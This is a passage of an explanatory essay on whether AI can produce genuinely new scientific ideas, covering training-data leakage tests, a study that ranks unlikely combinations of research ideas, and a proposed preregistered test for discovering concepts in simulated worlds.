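Keeping later knowledge out is also difficult. Archives contain wrong dates, and a scan of an old book may include a modern introduction. Zhang reports that the 1930 model sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a way to measure such leaks with questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff suggests that later text got in. This method detects leaks about famous events better than leaks about physics, even though one paragraph on photons could affect a claimed rediscovery in physics more than a hundred paragraphs on elections.

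New mathematical results offer a different kind of evidence, because a model cannot have read an answer that nobody had found. In May 2026, an AI disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős proposed about 80 years earlier. Zhang reports that Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist who worked with Vafa on the orbit study, considers this a real conceptual advance because the AI introduced some new, small-scale abstractions. But Mullainathan says it also combined ideas already in the literature, and he does not compare it to Einstein's leap.

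### Ideas that researchers are unlikely to have

Language models may also filter their own suggestions. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* argues that training pushes them towards the consensus of a field and away from unusual ideas. Researchers who ask a model for new hypotheses could then see mostly familiar ones, even if the model can produce others.

In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) tried to search for the missing ideas directly. They broke 16,068 papers about language models into 273 recurring ideas, such as a training technique or a method of evaluation. One network learned which ideas tend to appear together in a paper, and its score *C* measures how coherent a new combination is. Another learned which ideas belong together in a researcher's work, and its score *U* is high if no group of authors seems likely to propose the combination. The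 program puts both scores on a common scale and ranks every set of three ideas by (1 − β)*C* + β*U*. A larger β favours combinations that are less likely to occur to anyone.

As a test, Artiles and colleagues rebuilt the system using only papers from before 2025. They then counted how many of the top 10,000 combinations, out of about 1.1 million, appeared in papers from 2025. In the table, a combination is new if its three ideas had never appeared together in an earlier paper in the collection.

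| Weight on unlikely ideas (β) | Combinations found in 2025 papers | New combinations among them |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice (expected) | 21 | 12 |
| 0 | 762 | 29 |
| 0.4 | 453 | 40 |
| 0.6 | 31 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

A moderate preference for unlikely ideas therefore found more of the new combinations, while a strong one found none. The combinations at the bottom of the table could still be valuable. The test counts an idea as a success only if people published it within a year, which excludes any idea that would not occur to anybody.

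The system also produced more varied ideas than a language model. Artiles and colleagues estimate that 300 ideas from separate requests to Claude included about 57 distinct ones, compared with 225 from their own system. Human raters saw ten ideas from each source and judged the two sources equally good overall.

"Alien" has a weaker meaning here than in the rest of the debate. Every component came from a human-written paper. Pierucci and colleagues point out that people can understand and assess such an idea once someone states it. The study shows that a machine can find combinations that a research community is likely to miss, but it does not test whether a machine would develop different components.

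### A test with fewer filters

In a fairer test, a program would generate several hundred simulated worlds from random rules, so that researchers would not be choosing laws they already knew. The test would use ordinary networks trained from scratch, because language models already contain human concepts. Each world would be described in several sets of variables. For the oscillator, some networks would receive position and velocity, and others the scrambled pair *a* and *b*. If all the networks represented energy after training, the choice of input could not explain it. If each kept the variables it had received, a match with human concepts would show only that people had supplied those concepts.

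The researchers would publish the number of runs, the stopping rule and the method of analysis before they began, and report every result. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) registered its plans in advance and released its prompts, the models' responses and the judges' verdicts, so readers can check for omissions.

If systems were scored on their predictions rather than on agreement with a known formula, a network with an unfamiliar but accurate theory would do as well as one that had found the expected law. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) already scores this way, using forecasts for experimental conditions that the system has not seen.

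The researchers would look for concepts only after scoring. They would first find internal quantities that change the forecasts when altered, without trying to name them. A separate team would then try to match these quantities to known concepts, without knowing that some particular ones were decoys from untrained networks. Matches to decoys would show how often people see a familiar concept where there is none. The researchers would then try to teach people to use the quantities that nobody could match, and compare their progress with that of a group who practised without the lessons. The AlphaZero study had no such group.

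Complete reporting would also make negative results informative. If 300 independent runs produced no concept that people failed to learn, the true rate would probably be below 1 per cent (the upper limit of a 95 per cent confidence interval is about 3/300). This would hold only for worlds like those tested and for concepts the search could have detected.

One filter would remain because people would still write the program that generates the worlds, so each world would have at least one description short enough for a person to program. The researchers could reduce this bias by adding recordings of real systems that nobody has described with a few variables, such as the fireplace flames that Chen and colleagues filmed. They would not know the right law for the flames, but they could still score the forecasts against what the flames did next.
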